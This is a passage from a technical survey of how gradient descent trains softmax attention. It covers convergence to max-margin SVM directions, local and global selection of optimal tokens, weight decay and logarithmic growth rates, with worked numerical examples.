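once R is large. (If g were zero or negative, some input would keep at least 1/T of its weight on non-optimal tokens, and the loss could not approach L*.) The second step uses the fact that p* is a sum, with nonnegative coefficients, of key differences between optimal tokens and their neighbors. The vector p̄(R) has a dot product of at least g with each of these differences. Working this through, the correlation between p̄(R) and the SVM direction, meaning the cosine of the angle between them, is at least

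1 − ln M/(mR),

which tends to 1. Tarzanagh and colleagues argue by contradiction instead, but their proof for W also ends with an explicit radius in which the numbers of inputs and tokens and the score gaps appear only inside a logarithm.

The logarithm can still matter at realistic norms. In the running example with the correlation loss ℓ(u) = −u, lowering B's score from 1 to −95 makes the excess loss 5s_A + 100s_B, so weight on B adds twenty times as much loss as the same weight on A. The SVM direction for C, about (−0.10, 0.995), does not account for this difference. Its gap is 1.005 over A and 1.104 over B. The direction (−0.6, 0.8) has a smaller margin because its gap over A is only 0.86, but its gap over B is 1.46.

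| R | Excess loss, SVM direction (margin 1.005) | Excess loss, (−0.6, 0.8) (margin 0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.0018 | 0.00097 |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 40 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Up to a norm of about 13, the direction that suppresses the high-loss token B has the lower loss. Beyond that, the direction with the larger margin does, and by R = 40 its excess loss is about 240 times smaller than the other's. The minimizer p̄(R) turns gradually toward the SVM direction. It is about 17 degrees away at R = 10, 8 degrees at R = 20 and less than a tenth of a degree at R = 100.

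If several tokens share the top score, the SVM only has to put one of them ahead of all the non-optimal tokens, and the solution may no longer be unique. Tarzanagh and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with optimal keys at 1 and −1 and a non-optimal key at 0. Both p = 1 and p = −1 solve the problem, but their midpoint p = 0 does not separate either optimal key from the non-optimal one. The theorem then guarantees only that p̄(R), suitably scaled, gets arbitrarily close to the set of solutions. Julistiono and colleagues extend the exponential bounds to other norms on W, in a setting where the value head is also trained.

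### Minimizers confined to a cone

The global path always ends at the optimal tokens, so it can't explain runs that converge to other tokens. To explain those runs, Tarzanagh and colleagues minimize the loss only over a cone of vectors whose correlation with a given unit vector q is at least 1 − ε and whose norm is at least R₀. The local path consists of the lowest-loss vectors in this cone with norm at most R, as R grows.

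The first paper shows that the local path can converge to the direction q only if q is the SVM direction of a locally optimal choice of tokens. For any other q, either the path's norm stays bounded or its direction does not tend to q, however narrow the cone and however large R₀. The result assumes that all tokens in an input have different scores and that the keys are in general position, which means roughly that any d of the key differences are linearly independent and that no vector gives d + 1 of them the same nonzero gap. A tiny random perturbation of the keys ensures general position.

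The proof rules out every other q by finding something better nearby. With the running example's original scores of 0, 1 and 5, there are three ways for a direction to fail:

- **A tie.** Along (1, 1.1), B and C have equal logits, and the output tends to 3, the average of their scores. A slight tilt toward C sends the output to 5 instead.
- **A better token close behind.** Along (2, 1), B has the highest logit, but C is second and has a higher score. Far out, moving further outward raises the loss, as it did for B when C's key was at (0.1, 1), so the minimizers stay at a finite norm.
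- **A margin that could be larger.** Along (4, −3), B is selected and A, which scores lower, is second. The margin is 0.8, and tilting toward (1, 0) increases it. By the exponential argument, the tilted direction has a lower loss at every large enough norm.

Of all the directions in the plane, only two survive: the SVM direction for C and the direction (1, 0) for B.

The second paper proves a result in the opposite direction, that a suitable local path converges to a locally optimal SVM solution. It uses a differently shaped cone, in which every input has some token that scores lower than the chosen one but has a logit at least ε‖W‖ above those of all tokens that score higher than the chosen one. Tarzanagh and colleagues describe the low-scoring tokens as a barrier that keeps the optimization away from the high-scoring ones. The SVM solution lies in this cone for small enough ε if the chosen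 tokens are locally optimal, and outside it for every ε if they are not.

To choose B in the running example, A's logit must exceed C's, which gives the condition

0.1p₁ − p₂ ≥ ε‖p‖.

The direction (1, 0) meets this condition for any ε up to 0.1. Inside the cone, C has at most e^(−ε‖p‖) times A's weight. The output falls short of B's score by s_A − 4s_C, which is positive once ‖p‖ exceeds (ln 4)/ε. For ε = 0.1 that is 13.9, the same radius at which A's effect overtook C's in the earlier calculation along (R, 0). Beyond that radius, no point in the cone does better than selecting B alone, and the minimizers go to infinity in the direction that separates B with the largest margin. For small ε, the cone covers almost half the plane.

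If the chosen tokens are the optimal ones, no token has a higher score, so the condition imposes no constraint. The cone is then the whole space, and the global theorem is a special case.

These results make it likely that gradient descent, when its weights diverge, converges to a locally optimal SVM direction, because descent moves toward lower loss and every other direction has lower loss nearby. This is not a proof, since the theorem covers only the lowest-loss point in the cone at each norm, and a descent iterate doesn't have to be that point. The theorem is also about the single vector p, though the second paper relies on it when discussing W. That paper describes the theorem and its experiments together as strong evidence, and states that other limits remain possible in principle.

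The first paper's experiments agree with the theorem. Tarzanagh and colleagues ran normalized gradient descent on random problems with four inputs of six tokens each, in 2 to 500 dimensions. In less than 1% of the problems, the run selected one token per input even though a neighbor had a higher score. The scores in these problems were typically almost tied, and 1,000 steps may be too few to separate such tokens. The final weights still had an average correlation above 0.99 with the max-margin solution for the selected tokens.

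### What the path cannot show

The minimizer p̄(R) is the best point at its radius, however far it lies from the best point at a slightly smaller radius. The path can therefore jump. Consider one input with one-dimensional keys:

| Token | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.1 |

C is optimal, and a positive p separates it from the others, but with a margin of only 0.01. Even at p = 100, C has less than three times A's weight and the output is about 0.8. A negative p selects B at a much smaller magnitude, with an output close to 1. The minimizer is therefore p = −R until R reaches about 230, and p = +R after that. The limit is positive, as the theorem guarantees, but gradient descent takes small steps and cannot jump from −R to +R. Starting from zero, it moves in the negative direction and continues toward selecting B.

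For the same reason, the global theorem doesn't rule out finite points where the gradient is zero. It shows that the best points go to infinity, but a run could still stop at a worse one. Computing the path to check is also hard, because finding p̄(R) is a nonconvex problem. Outside very small examples, a solver may return a local minimizer with no sign that it isn't the global one.

The path also doesn't show how many steps training takes. Tarzanagh and colleagues describe R as a proxy for the number of gradient steps, since the weights grow during training. The bound 1 − ln M/(mR) shows how close the minimizer is to the SVM direction at a given norm, but the number of steps needed to reach that norm depends on the gradient, which shrinks as the softmax saturates.

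### Weight decay as a finite radius

One common training method does aim for a particular point on the path. Weight decay adds a penalty (λ/2)‖p‖² to the loss, which keeps the weights finite. Let p_λ be the minimizer of the penalized loss, and let R be its norm. No vector of norm at most R can have a lower unpenalized loss, because it would then have a lower total as well. So p_λ is also a minimizer of L under the norm limit R. (The converse can fail: because the loss is not convex, some points on the path may correspond to no λ.)

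Reducing λ increases the norm R of p_λ. When the excess loss is of order exp(−mR), the minimum lies where the rate at which the loss falls with R, of order m·exp(−mR), equals the rate at which the penalty rises, λR. R therefore grows roughly like ln(1/λ)/m. The next table gives the minimizers for the running example with its original scores and the correlation loss.

| λ | Norm of p_λ | Softmax weight left on A and B | Angle to the SVM direction |
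|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 6.5% | 12.7° |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 1.0% | 9.8° |
| 10⁻⁴ | 8.8 | 0.02% | 6.3° |
| 10⁻⁸ | 17.2 | 0.000003% | 3.1° |

The softmax looks saturated long before the direction has converged. At λ = 0.01, C already has 99% of the weight, but p_λ is almost 10 degrees from the SVM direction, and even a penalty a million times smaller leaves an error of 3 degrees. Convergence is slow here because B's gap is only about 10% larger than A's. B therefore influences the minimizer until the norm is large, even though B is not a neighbor token and has no effect on the SVM solution.

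The theorem describes the limit as λ goes to zero, which Tarzanagh and colleagues call vanishing regularization. For a layer trained with a fixed λ, the minimizer of the penalized loss is a better prediction of the learned weights than the SVM direction, provided training finds the global minimum. A run that starts near another locally optimal direction can stop at a local minimum of the penalized loss, where most attention is on a different token.

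## Whether gradient descent reaches the best tokens or a local choice

Gradient descent follows the slope from its starting point, so it can end at a different SVM direction than the regularization path does. Local theorems show that gradient descent converges to a locally optimal direction once it is close to it, while global theorems give conditions under which it reaches the optimal tokens from any starting direction.

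### Starting near a locally optimal direction

Tarzanagh and colleagues prove the local theorem for a single trained vector p. Each choice of locally optimal tokens has an attention SVM, whose solution gives a direction. For some R and μ, the gradient is never zero in the cone of vectors whose norm is at least R and whose correlation with this direction is at least 1 − μ. If gradient descent starts anywhere in this cone, the norm of p goes to infinity and p/‖p‖ converges to the SVM direction. The second paper proves the same for the matrix W.

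The proof requires a step size of at most 1/L, where L bounds how fast the gradient can change. For the running example with the correlation loss ℓ(u) = −u, the paper's formula gives a maximum step size of about 0.002, though larger steps may also work.

The proof starts in a cone around the SVM direction, far from the origin, where nearly all the attention weight not on the chosen tokens is on their neighbors, which all have lower scores. Moving along the SVM direction takes weight away from these neighbors and lowers the loss, so the gradient can't be zero. With a step size η of at most 1/L, each step lowers the loss by at least η/2 times the squared norm of the gradient. The loss is bounded below, so the gradient must shrink toward zero. Since the gradient isn't zero at any finite point of the cone, the parameter norm must go to infinity.

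The third part concerns the direction. Suppose p has drifted away from the SVM direction. Some chosen token then has a smaller lead than the SVM solution would give it at the same norm, and the tokens just behind it hold most of the misplaced weight. The gradient mainly works to increase that lead, which moves p back toward the SVM solution. In formal terms, for any small π and a large enough norm, the negative gradient satisfies

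(component along p) ≤ (1 + π) · (component along the SVM direction).

Added up over many steps, this makes p's component along the SVM direction nearly as large as p itself.

The starting point in the theorem can be any point of a run, so if a run from the origin enters the cone after a thousand steps, the theorem applies from then on. The theorem only shows that suitable values of μ and R exist, so we need an example to see how large they are.

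### The region that leads to B

In the running example, B is locally optimal and its SVM direction is (1, 0), although C has a much higher score. At p = (R, 0), with the correlation loss, the outward pull of the negative gradient is about

e⁻ᴿ − 4.4e^(−1.1R).

This is positive when R exceeds 10 ln 4.4, or about 14.8. That threshold is only a first-order balance on the ray itself, not the edge of the region from which runs reach B. The gradient also has a sideways component of about 4e^(−1.1R), which always points toward C. At R = 20 it is still a third larger than the outward component.

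To find out where a run ends, we can track how C's weight compares with A's. While B holds nearly all the weight, the negative gradient is close to

s_A(k_B − k_A) + 4s_C(k_C − k_B),

because A's score is 1 below B's and C's is 4 above. The logarithm of s_C/s_A equals (k_C − k_A)ᵀp, so under very small steps it changes at the rate

−0.1s_A + 4.44s_C.

If A has more than 44.4 times C's weight, this rate is negative. C's weight then shrinks relative to A's, its influence on the gradient fades, and p goes to infinity in B's direction. If A has less than 44.4 times C's weight, C's weight grows relative to A's until C dominates the gradient and p turns toward C.

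On the ray (R, 0), A has e^(0.1R) times C's weight, so the switch comes at R = 10 ln 44.4, or about 37.9.

| Starting point | A's weight ÷ C's weight | First movement | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 2.7 | Inward and toward C | C |
| (20, 0) | 7.4 | Outward and toward C | C |
| (40, 0) | 55 | Mostly outward | B |
| (10, −5) | 403 | Mostly outward | B |

The run from (20, 0) first moves outward, as the first-order balance predicts, but still ends at C. The run from (10, −5) starts with a much smaller norm and in a direction 27 degrees away from (1, 0), yet it reaches B.

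A symmetric cone around (1, 0) fits this region poorly. A and C have equal logits along (1, 0.1), which is 5.7 degrees from B's direction, so the cone must extend less than that on each side. A cone that extends 3 degrees on each side would need R to be about 80. The theorem's cone is narrow because the proof's guarantee has to hold for every dataset, and the true region can be much wider on one side.

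At norms this large, training would also appear to have stopped. At (40, 0), the gradient has a length of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so with a step size of 0.002, gradient descent would need roughly 10²⁰ steps to move by one unit.

A run from the origin avoids these problems and selects C. Its first step, proportional to (−0.43, 1), raises C's logit above the other two. With very small steps, the logistic loss gives the same path, because with only one input the choice of loss changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

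### Equal scores

Tarzanagh and colleagues also prove a global theorem, under the assumption that all non-optimal tokens in an input have the same score. To see what this assumption does, let hₜ be the logit that the SVM solution for the optimal tokens gives to token t. If p moves along that solution, the output (times the label) rises at the rate

Σₜ sₜhₜγₜ − (Σₜ sₜhₜ)(Σₜ sₜγₜ).

This is the covariance between logits and scores under the current softmax weights, and it can be negative. In the running example, when B holds nearly all the weight, the covariance is negative exactly where A has more than 44.4 times C's weight. In that region, moving toward C's SVM direction takes weight from B and gives more of it to A than to C, which raises the loss.

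Now suppose the non-optimal tokens all have the score γ′, and the optimal token has the score γ* and the weight s*. The covariance becomes

(γ* − γ′) · s*(1 − s*) · (h* − h̄),

where h̄ is the weighted average of the other tokens' logits. Every factor is positive, since the SVM solution puts the optimal token at least 1 ahead. So the loss always falls when p moves in the global max-margin direction, wherever p is. There are no points with zero gradient, and gradient descent with a small enough step drives the norm to infinity from every start. This much holds for any number of inputs.

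With one input, the direction also converges to the global solution, and the definition of local optimality suggests why. Every SVM solution for a single input has at least one neighbor token, because otherwise the weights could be shortened without breaking a constraint. To be locally optimal, a token must outscore its neighbors. A non-optimal token can't do this, because it ties with the other non-optimal tokens and scores below the optimal one.

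If B's score in the running example drops from 1 to 0, B ties with A, and even a run that starts at (40, 0) eventually turns back toward C. Tarzanagh and colleagues plot runs from various starting points with the same three key positions, and all of them converge to the direction that selects the optimal token.

Even when A and B have nearly equal scores, gradient descent isn't guaranteed to reach the best token from every start. If B's score is 0.01, it still outscores A, its only neighbor, so it's still locally optimal. But A now needs about 5,500 times C's weight for the run to end at B. On the ray (R, 0), that happens only beyond R = 86, up from 38 when B's advantage over A was a hundred times larger. A threshold remains for any positive advantage, however small. This hardly matters for runs that begin with small weights, since they start far from such points.

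### Why one input is a special case

With several inputs, equal scores among each input's non-optimal tokens no longer guarantee that gradient descent selects the optimal ones. Tarzanagh and colleagues give an example with two inputs of two tokens each in two dimensions. Each input has only one non-optimal token, so the equal-score assumption holds automatically. Two runs from different starting points converge to different SVM solutions, only one of which selects both optimal tokens.

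A problem of this kind is easy to write down:

| Input | Key of the better token (score 1) | Key of the worse token (score 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | (0, 0) |

The SVM for the two better tokens requires p₁ ≥ 1 and −2p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1, and its solution is (1, 3). If we instead choose the better token in input 1 and the worse one in input 2, the constraints are p₁ ≥ 1 and 2p₁ − p₂ ≥ 1, and the solution is (1, 0). This solution satisfies the second constraint strictly, since the left side is 2, so input 2 has no neighbor tokens. Local optimality therefore places no condition on input 2, and this choice is locally optimal.

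Suppose gradient descent on the correlation loss starts at (3, 0) and takes very small steps. Input 1 is not yet fully saturated, so its gradient keeps increasing p₁. This raises the loss on input 2, but input 2 is already so saturated on its worse token that its gradient is much weaker. Over the whole run, p₂ rises by only about 0.06 while p₁ grows without limit. The loss approaches −0.5, although its floor is −1. On the same data, a run from the origin converges to the direction of (1, 3), and its loss approaches the floor.

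One can thus check any real run with a fixed value head by computing L* from the scores and comparing it with the final loss. If the loss levels off well above L*, either the softmax has not saturated or the run has selected the wrong token in at least one input.

Published statements about equal scores have disagreed on whether gradient descent reaches the global direction. The first version of the second paper stated that gradient descent on W converges to it for any number of inputs. The published version of the first paper proves this only for one input and calls the restriction tight. *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2024) reports that the global results in both papers cover only a single input.

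The two-input problem is a counterexample to the broader statement for W as well as p. When both inputs have the same query, the path of W mirrors the path of p. With two different queries of equal length, the bad local direction still exists as long as the angle between them is less than 60 degrees. Excluding a few unlucky datasets doesn't rescue the statement, because small changes to the tokens still leave slack in the second constraint. The revised version of the second paper no longer makes the claim. For equal scores and any n, it proves only that there are no points with zero gradient and that the norm diverges, and it credits the one-input theorem to the first paper.

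### A first step that separates the tokens

The revised version proves a different global theorem, which needs no assumption about how the non-optimal scores compare with each other. It looks at the gradient at W = 0. All tokens in an input have the same softmax weight there, so the negative gradient has a simple form:

−∇L(0) = (1/n) Σᵢ |ℓ′(γ̄ᵢ)| · (1/T) Σₜ (γᵢₜ − γ̄ᵢ) xᵢₜzᵢᵀ,

where γ̄ᵢ is the average score in input i. The condition is that this matrix, used as W, already gives the optimal token in every input a higher logit than any other token. One can check that before training, at the cost of a single gradient.

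In the theorem, gradient descent starts from zero and takes a very long first step, of length R, in this direction. Later steps have constant size. If all later weights separate the optimal tokens by at least a fixed margin relative to the weights' norm, the norm diverges and the direction of the weights converges to the global SVM solution.

The result depends heavily on its conditions. The condition on the first gradient concerns the data, but the one on later weights concerns the run itself. The paper gives an inequality that would keep the run inside the required set and describes it as essentially tight, but the inequality has to hold throughout that set, and a quick look at a dataset wouldn't show whether it does. The long first step is also unusual. It takes the weights to a point where the softmax is nearly saturated on the right tokens, after which the proof resembles that of the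 local theorem.

The condition rules out starts where the inputs' gradients conflict. The running example satisfies it, since (−0.43, 1) ranks C first. The two-input problem does not, because the first step with the correlation loss is proportional to (−1, 1), which helps input 2 but lowers the logit of the better token in input 1. The run from the origin still reaches the optimal tokens, because input 2 soon saturates and input 1 then has the stronger gradient. A separating first step is therefore not necessary.

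With several inputs, the loss function also affects which input has the most influence early in training. Tarzanagh and colleagues trained on inputs whose optimal tokens had different scores. They estimate that once attention roughly selects an optimal token with score γ, the size of that input's gradient is proportional to |ℓ′(γ)| · γ. If the scores are 1 and 5, the input with the score of 5 has a gradient five times as large under the correlation loss. Under the logistic loss, its gradient is about one-eighth as large, because the model already classifies that input with confidence. In their plots, the early path bends toward the high-scoring token under the correlation loss and toward the low-scoring token under the logistic loss. The SVM for a given choice of tokens doesn't depend on the loss, but when several locally optimal choices exist, an early detour could take a run into a different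 region.

### Nearly orthogonal tokens

Vasudeva and colleagues prove global convergence for more than one input. They keep the equal-score assumption and also assume that the tokens of different inputs are nearly orthogonal and that training starts from small weights.

Orthogonality removes the conflict in the two-input problem. The better tokens' keys, (1, 0) and (−2, 1), point in partly opposite directions, so increasing the margin in one input reduces it in the other. This interference creates the bad local direction because it is strong enough to make input 2 select the wrong token by a larger margin than the SVM requires. If the two key differences were nearly orthogonal, solving the SVM for input 1 would barely change input 2's logits. The SVM would then have to enforce input 2's constraint separately, with equality. This would make the better token in input 2 a neighbor of the worse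 one, so the bad choice would no longer be locally optimal.

In exact terms, the squared length of every token must be at least

4nΥT

times the size of its inner product with any non-optimal token from another input, where Υ depends on the token scores. A second inequality lets optimal tokens of the same class point in similar directions, which does no harm because they help each other. As an example of such data, Vasudeva and colleagues describe inputs in which the optimal token is one of two orthogonal class vectors plus noise and the other tokens are pure noise. They show that the tokens are nearly orthogonal with high probability if d is at least of order n²T², up to logarithmic factors.

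This condition is strict. With 100 inputs of 10 tokens and Υ = 1, the factor 4nΥT is 4,000. Two random vectors in d dimensions typically have an inner product of 1/√d times their squared length, so d would have to be above 16 million to meet it. The conditions are only sufficient, as Vasudeva and colleagues point out, and global convergence may well be common in far lower dimensions.

The proof divides the inputs into three groups at each step: those that violate the SVM constraints or barely satisfy them, those that satisfy them with a small gap, and those that satisfy them with a large gap. An input in the first group could get stuck on a wrong token while the others dominate the gradient. The proof rules this out by showing that whenever an input violates its constraints, the softmax weight of its optimal token does not decrease. That input therefore keeps a sizable gradient, while the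 gradients of inputs in the third group vanish. In the two-input problem, by contrast, the optimal token of input 2 kept losing weight in the run from (3, 0).

"Global" here means from any direction of the starting weights. Their size must still be small, because a nearly saturated softmax has almost no gradient. The main theorem covers normalized gradient descent and gives a convergence rate, and a companion theorem covers ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size. Vasudeva and colleagues remark that, for a trained value head, their results could also extend to non-optimal scores that differ slightly. They name relaxing the equal-score assumption as a goal for future work.

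### What happens on random data

None of these theorems covers a typical small problem, where scores are arbitrary and tokens overlap. Experiments with random data measure how often gradient descent finds the optimal tokens anyway.

For the second paper, Tarzanagh's group trained W in a cross-attention layer on 500 random problems for each dimension d, each problem with five inputs of five tokens. Each run converged to the global direction, to another locally optimal direction, or to neither. The share of runs that converged to the global direction grew with d and approached 100%. This share also rose with d in all further experiments with 5, 10 or 20 inputs, and with 5, 10 or 20 tokens per input.

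In its experiments on random problems for p, the first paper counted a run as saturated if the selected tokens had an average softmax weight of at least 1 − 10⁻⁵. In two dimensions, a large share of runs never saturated, because the plane offers few ways to separate tokens and p often settled at a finite size. In higher dimensions, nearly all runs saturated, and the share that converged to the global direction increased with d.

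When gradient descent ends at a local choice, the margin helps predict which one. The second paper compares the margin of the global SVM solution with that of the solution gradient descent found, using random tokens from the unit sphere. Where the global margin was small, or the global SVM had no solution, gradient descent tended to end at a choice with a larger margin. The one-dimensional example in which C had a margin of only 0.01 fits this pattern, as does the two-input problem, where the global margin is 0.32 and the local one is 1. With a larger margin, the softmax saturates at a smaller norm.

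These experiments suggest that gradient descent usually finds the optimal tokens when layers are wide, but they are less informative about any particular dataset. Even if one run reaches the global direction, a run from a different starting point on the same data might end elsewhere.

### The overparameterization conjecture

A layer is overparameterized if it has many more weights than it needs to separate the tokens. The second paper conjectures that enough overparameterization guarantees global convergence, even if the non-optimal tokens have unequal scores. The conjecture requires a unique optimal token in every input and two geometric conditions.

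The first condition is that every non-optimal token is a neighbor in the global SVM, so that all constraints hold with equality. This has the same effect on the covariance as equal scores. All non-optimal tokens now have the same logit under the SVM solution, exactly 1 below the optimal token, and the covariance reduces to

s*(γ* − γ̄′), multiplied by 1 − s*,

where γ̄′ is the weighted average score of the others. This is always positive. The gradient is therefore never zero at finite weights, and the norm diverges from every start, which the second paper proves.

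The other condition excludes bad local choices. For any choice that differs from the optimal one, there must be an input where the chosen token isn't optimal and the optimal token is its neighbor. The optimal token has a higher score, so the choice isn't locally optimal. This leaves the global direction as the only locally optimal one.

The running example fails both conditions. B isn't a neighbor of C in the global SVM, and C isn't a neighbor of B when we choose B. If we move C's key from (−0.1, 1) to (0.1, 1), both conditions hold. In the earlier calculation of the rate at which C gains on A, this move changes the term −0.1s_A to +0.1s_A. C now gains on A everywhere in the region where B has nearly all the weight, and no starting point leads gradient descent to B.

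The two-input problem shows that the first condition alone is not enough to ensure the right direction. The problem's global solution (1, 3) meets both constraints with equality, so every token is a neighbor, and the non-optimal scores are equal. The norm must therefore diverge, but a run from (3, 0) still diverges in the wrong direction, a case that only the second condition excludes.

Together, the two conditions imply that the weights grow without limit and that only one locally optimal direction exists. A complete proof would also have to show that the direction converges and that its limit is a locally optimal choice. The theorem about local regularization paths proves neither. The conjecture therefore covers only "almost all datasets" and requires a suitable constant step size. In 2024, Vasudeva and colleagues still listed overparameterization among the conditions for global convergence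 that future work should examine.

According to the second paper, independent tokens with no preferred direction should all become neighbors once d is somewhat above (T + n) log(T + n). This estimate extrapolates from results on ordinary SVMs, where all training points become support vectors in high dimension. Ignoring constants, the threshold is about 23 for five inputs of five tokens each, and about 15,000 for a thousand inputs of a thousand tokens each.

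In the 500-problem experiments, the first condition held more often as d grew, but less often than gradient descent reached the global direction. This is consistent with the condition being sufficient but not necessary. The test for the condition was loose because it only required the average gap between the optimal token and the others to be below 1.1. With 20 non-optimal tokens, a problem could pass even if the gap for one of them was almost 3.

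The second condition is much harder to check because it covers every possible choice of tokens. Five inputs of five tokens each give 3,125 choices, each with its own SVM. The paper suggests a stronger condition that might be easier to prove for random data: for every choice of tokens, all the optimal tokens left out are neighbors.

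## How fast the weights grow and align

Once the weights start to align with an SVM direction, the gradient shrinks exponentially as their norm grows. With a constant step size, the norm therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, and the direction takes far longer to converge than the softmax takes to saturate.

### Logarithmic growth

Let W_mm be the attention SVM solution for the tokens that training selects. Its margin is 1/‖W_mm‖, so at norm r in its direction, the loss exceeds its limit by about

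C·exp(−r/‖W_mm‖),

where C depends on the scores, the neighbor tokens and the slope of the loss function. If W already points in the SVM direction, the gradient's length is the derivative of this expression with respect to r. Treating gradient descent as continuous, with time t equal to the number of steps multiplied by the step size, we get

dr/dt = (C/‖W_mm‖)·exp(−r/‖W_mm‖).

The solution is r = ‖W_mm‖·ln(Ct/‖W_mm‖² + constant), so for large t the norm grows like ‖W_mm‖·log t.

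For the basic model with a fixed value head, this is a heuristic, because it assumes the direction has already converged. The closest theorem for constant step sizes, by Vasudeva and colleagues, bounds one minus the cosine between W and W_mm by ε + C_ε/‖W‖ for any small ε. It doesn't give the growth rate of ‖W‖.

Gonon and colleagues state a theorem with exactly this growth rate for a different loss, the negative logarithm of the softmax weight on the correct token. That loss is convex in W, so Soudry and colleagues' argument for logistic regression applies with small changes. But this loss requires labels that give the correct token's position, whereas the basic model has only a label for the whole input.

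The smallest example has two tokens with keys 0 and 1, scores 0 and 1, and the correlation loss ℓ(u) = −u. The only weight is a number p, which is also the logit gap. If s is the softmax weight on the better token, p grows at the rate s(1 − s), and starting from zero it satisfies

t = eᵖ − e⁻ᵖ + 2p.

At time 1,000 the logit gap is about 6.9, and the worse token gets about 10⁻³ of the attention. Training a thousand times longer, to time 1,000,000, only doubles the weight, which raises the gap to about 13.8 and cuts the worse token's share to about 10⁻⁶.

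Changing the key distance to D and the score gap to δ rescales time, so the logit gap at time t equals the gap that the original example reaches at time D²δt. Making the score gap 100 times larger adds only about 4.6 to the logit gap late in training. Shrinking the key distance to 0.1 makes the same logit gap take 100 times as long to reach, so tokens with similar keys separate slowly.

The slope of the loss function also scales the speed of training. In the running example, the output approaches 5, where the logistic loss has a slope of about 1/149. Late in training, gradient descent therefore needs about 149 times as many steps on the logistic loss as on the correlation loss to move the weights the same distance.

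### Squared loss halves the rate

Suppose the two-token layer instead has to output the better token's value, 1, and the loss is ½(1 − f)². The loss gradient is the error 1 − f times the derivative of the output f. Both factors shrink like exp(−r/‖W_mm‖), so the gradient shrinks like exp(−2r/‖W_mm‖) and the norm r grows like (‖W_mm‖/2)·log t. At time 1,000, the logit gap is about 3.7 and the worse token gets 2.3% of the attention. At time 1,000,000, the gap is about 7.3 and the worse token gets 0.07%.

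Gonon and colleagues prove this growth rate, under certain conditions, for a version of their Gaussian Match-and-Copy task. The task requires a model to find the token that matches the query and copy the token after it. In the full task, the tokens are independent Gaussian vectors, and the target is a fixed linear function of the vector to copy, plus noise. Nothing about the matching vector alone distinguishes it from the others, and each sequence has new vectors, so a model can't succeed by memorizing pairs.

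In the experiments, ordinary transformers learned this task abruptly. The loss stayed flat, dropped sharply and flattened out again near the noise level. During the drop, one attention head learned to attend to the previous token, and a head in a later layer learned to find the match and copy the token after it. Researchers have seen the same pair of heads form in language models, also during a sudden drop in loss.

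The heads were also useful on non-Gaussian data. Gonon and colleagues froze the inner layers of a trained transformer and fitted new input and output layers for Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. The model reached 90% accuracy with about a third of the computation needed to train from scratch. Recurrent and state-space models of similar size didn't solve the Gaussian task even with ten times the transformers' training budget. The best of them, S4, leveled off at about five times the noise floor.

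The growth theorem applies to a much simpler model and explains only the late phase of training, not the sudden drop. This model has no noise, the query is an exact copy of the matching token, and the target is an exact copy of the token after it. The first layer is a frozen previous-token head, which is equivalent to shifting the keys by one position. The value matrix is the identity, and gradient descent with a constant step size trains only W. The attention SVM requires the matching token's logit to exceed every other candidate's by at least 1.

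The theorem needs four conditions on the data. The SVM must have a solution, and its support vectors must be linearly independent. The target must not be a weighted average of the other tokens that the layer could copy. If it were, attention could blend those tokens and bring the loss to zero with finite weights. The differences between the target and these other tokens must also have positive inner products with one another. Otherwise, gradient descent might keep raising a wrong token's logit because that moves the blended output closer to the target. For Gaussian tokens, the last three conditions hold with high probability when the dimension is high enough.

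The remaining conditions concern the run itself. Its loss must go to zero, and the sum of its squared gradient lengths must be finite. Late in training, the neighbor tokens must hold nearly all the misplaced attention, and the interactions between them must settle down. The proof then compares W with the curve

(½·log t)·W_mm + a fixed correction

and shows that the distance between them stays bounded. No one can check the conditions on the run from the data alone, so the theorem can't predict in advance that a given run will align.

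Gonon and colleagues checked the conditions on one run with eight sequences of four tokens in 16 dimensions. Over 40,000 steps of size 0.001, W aligned closely with the SVM solution and its norm followed the predicted curve. The squared length of the gradient fell roughly like 1/t², as the growth law implies. In other configurations, the cosine between W and the SVM solution generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95, an angle of 18 to 37 degrees. Gonon and colleagues could not tell whether these runs were still converging slowly or had settled on another direction.

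### Steps of constant length

Normalized gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, so every step has the same length η however flat the loss is. With very small steps, it follows the same path as ordinary gradient descent but at a constant speed. The table compares the two methods on the running example with the correlation loss, both starting from the origin.

| Ordinary steps (step size 0.002) | Steps of length 0.01 | Softmax weight on A and B | Angle to the SVM direction |
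|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁵ | 900 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10° |
| 5 × 10⁸ | 1,600 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7° |
| 5 × 10¹¹ | 2,200 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5° |
| 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2,900 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 4° |

Early in training, B pushes p sideways, away from the SVM direction. This sideways component levels off at about 2 while p keeps growing, so the angle between p and the SVM direction shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the norm of p. The norm grows like log t with ordinary steps and like t with steps of constant length, so the angle shrinks like 1/log t and 1/t, respectively.

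Vasudeva and colleagues prove finite-time rates for normalized gradient descent with a fixed value head, under their conditions for global convergence (equal non-optimal scores, nearly orthogonal tokens and a small start). From here on, t is the number of steps. Let B be the length of the longest token. The norm of W then lies between

ηt/(4B²‖W_mm‖) and 2ηt.

After an initial period, the cosine between W and W_mm is at least 1 − C/t^(3/4). After a longer one, the softmax weight on every optimal token is at least

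1 / (1 + (T − 1)·exp(−ηt/(8B²‖W_mm‖²))),

so the misplaced attention shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

The paper also gives t^(−3/4) as the rate for the distance between the normalized matrices W/‖W‖ and W_mm/‖W_mm‖. But the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2(1 − cosine), so the bound on the cosine only implies a distance bound of t^(−3/8), the rate also used in the proof for the softmax weights. Under this bound, halving the angle takes about six times as many steps, whereas a 1/log t rate would require squaring the number of steps.

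### How the proof gets its rate

Linear growth is the easier part to prove. Each step has length η, so the norm can't grow faster than linearly. The equal-score assumption ensures that the normalized negative gradient always has a component of at least 1/(2B²‖W_mm‖) along the SVM direction. These components add up over t steps, so the norm also grows at least linearly.

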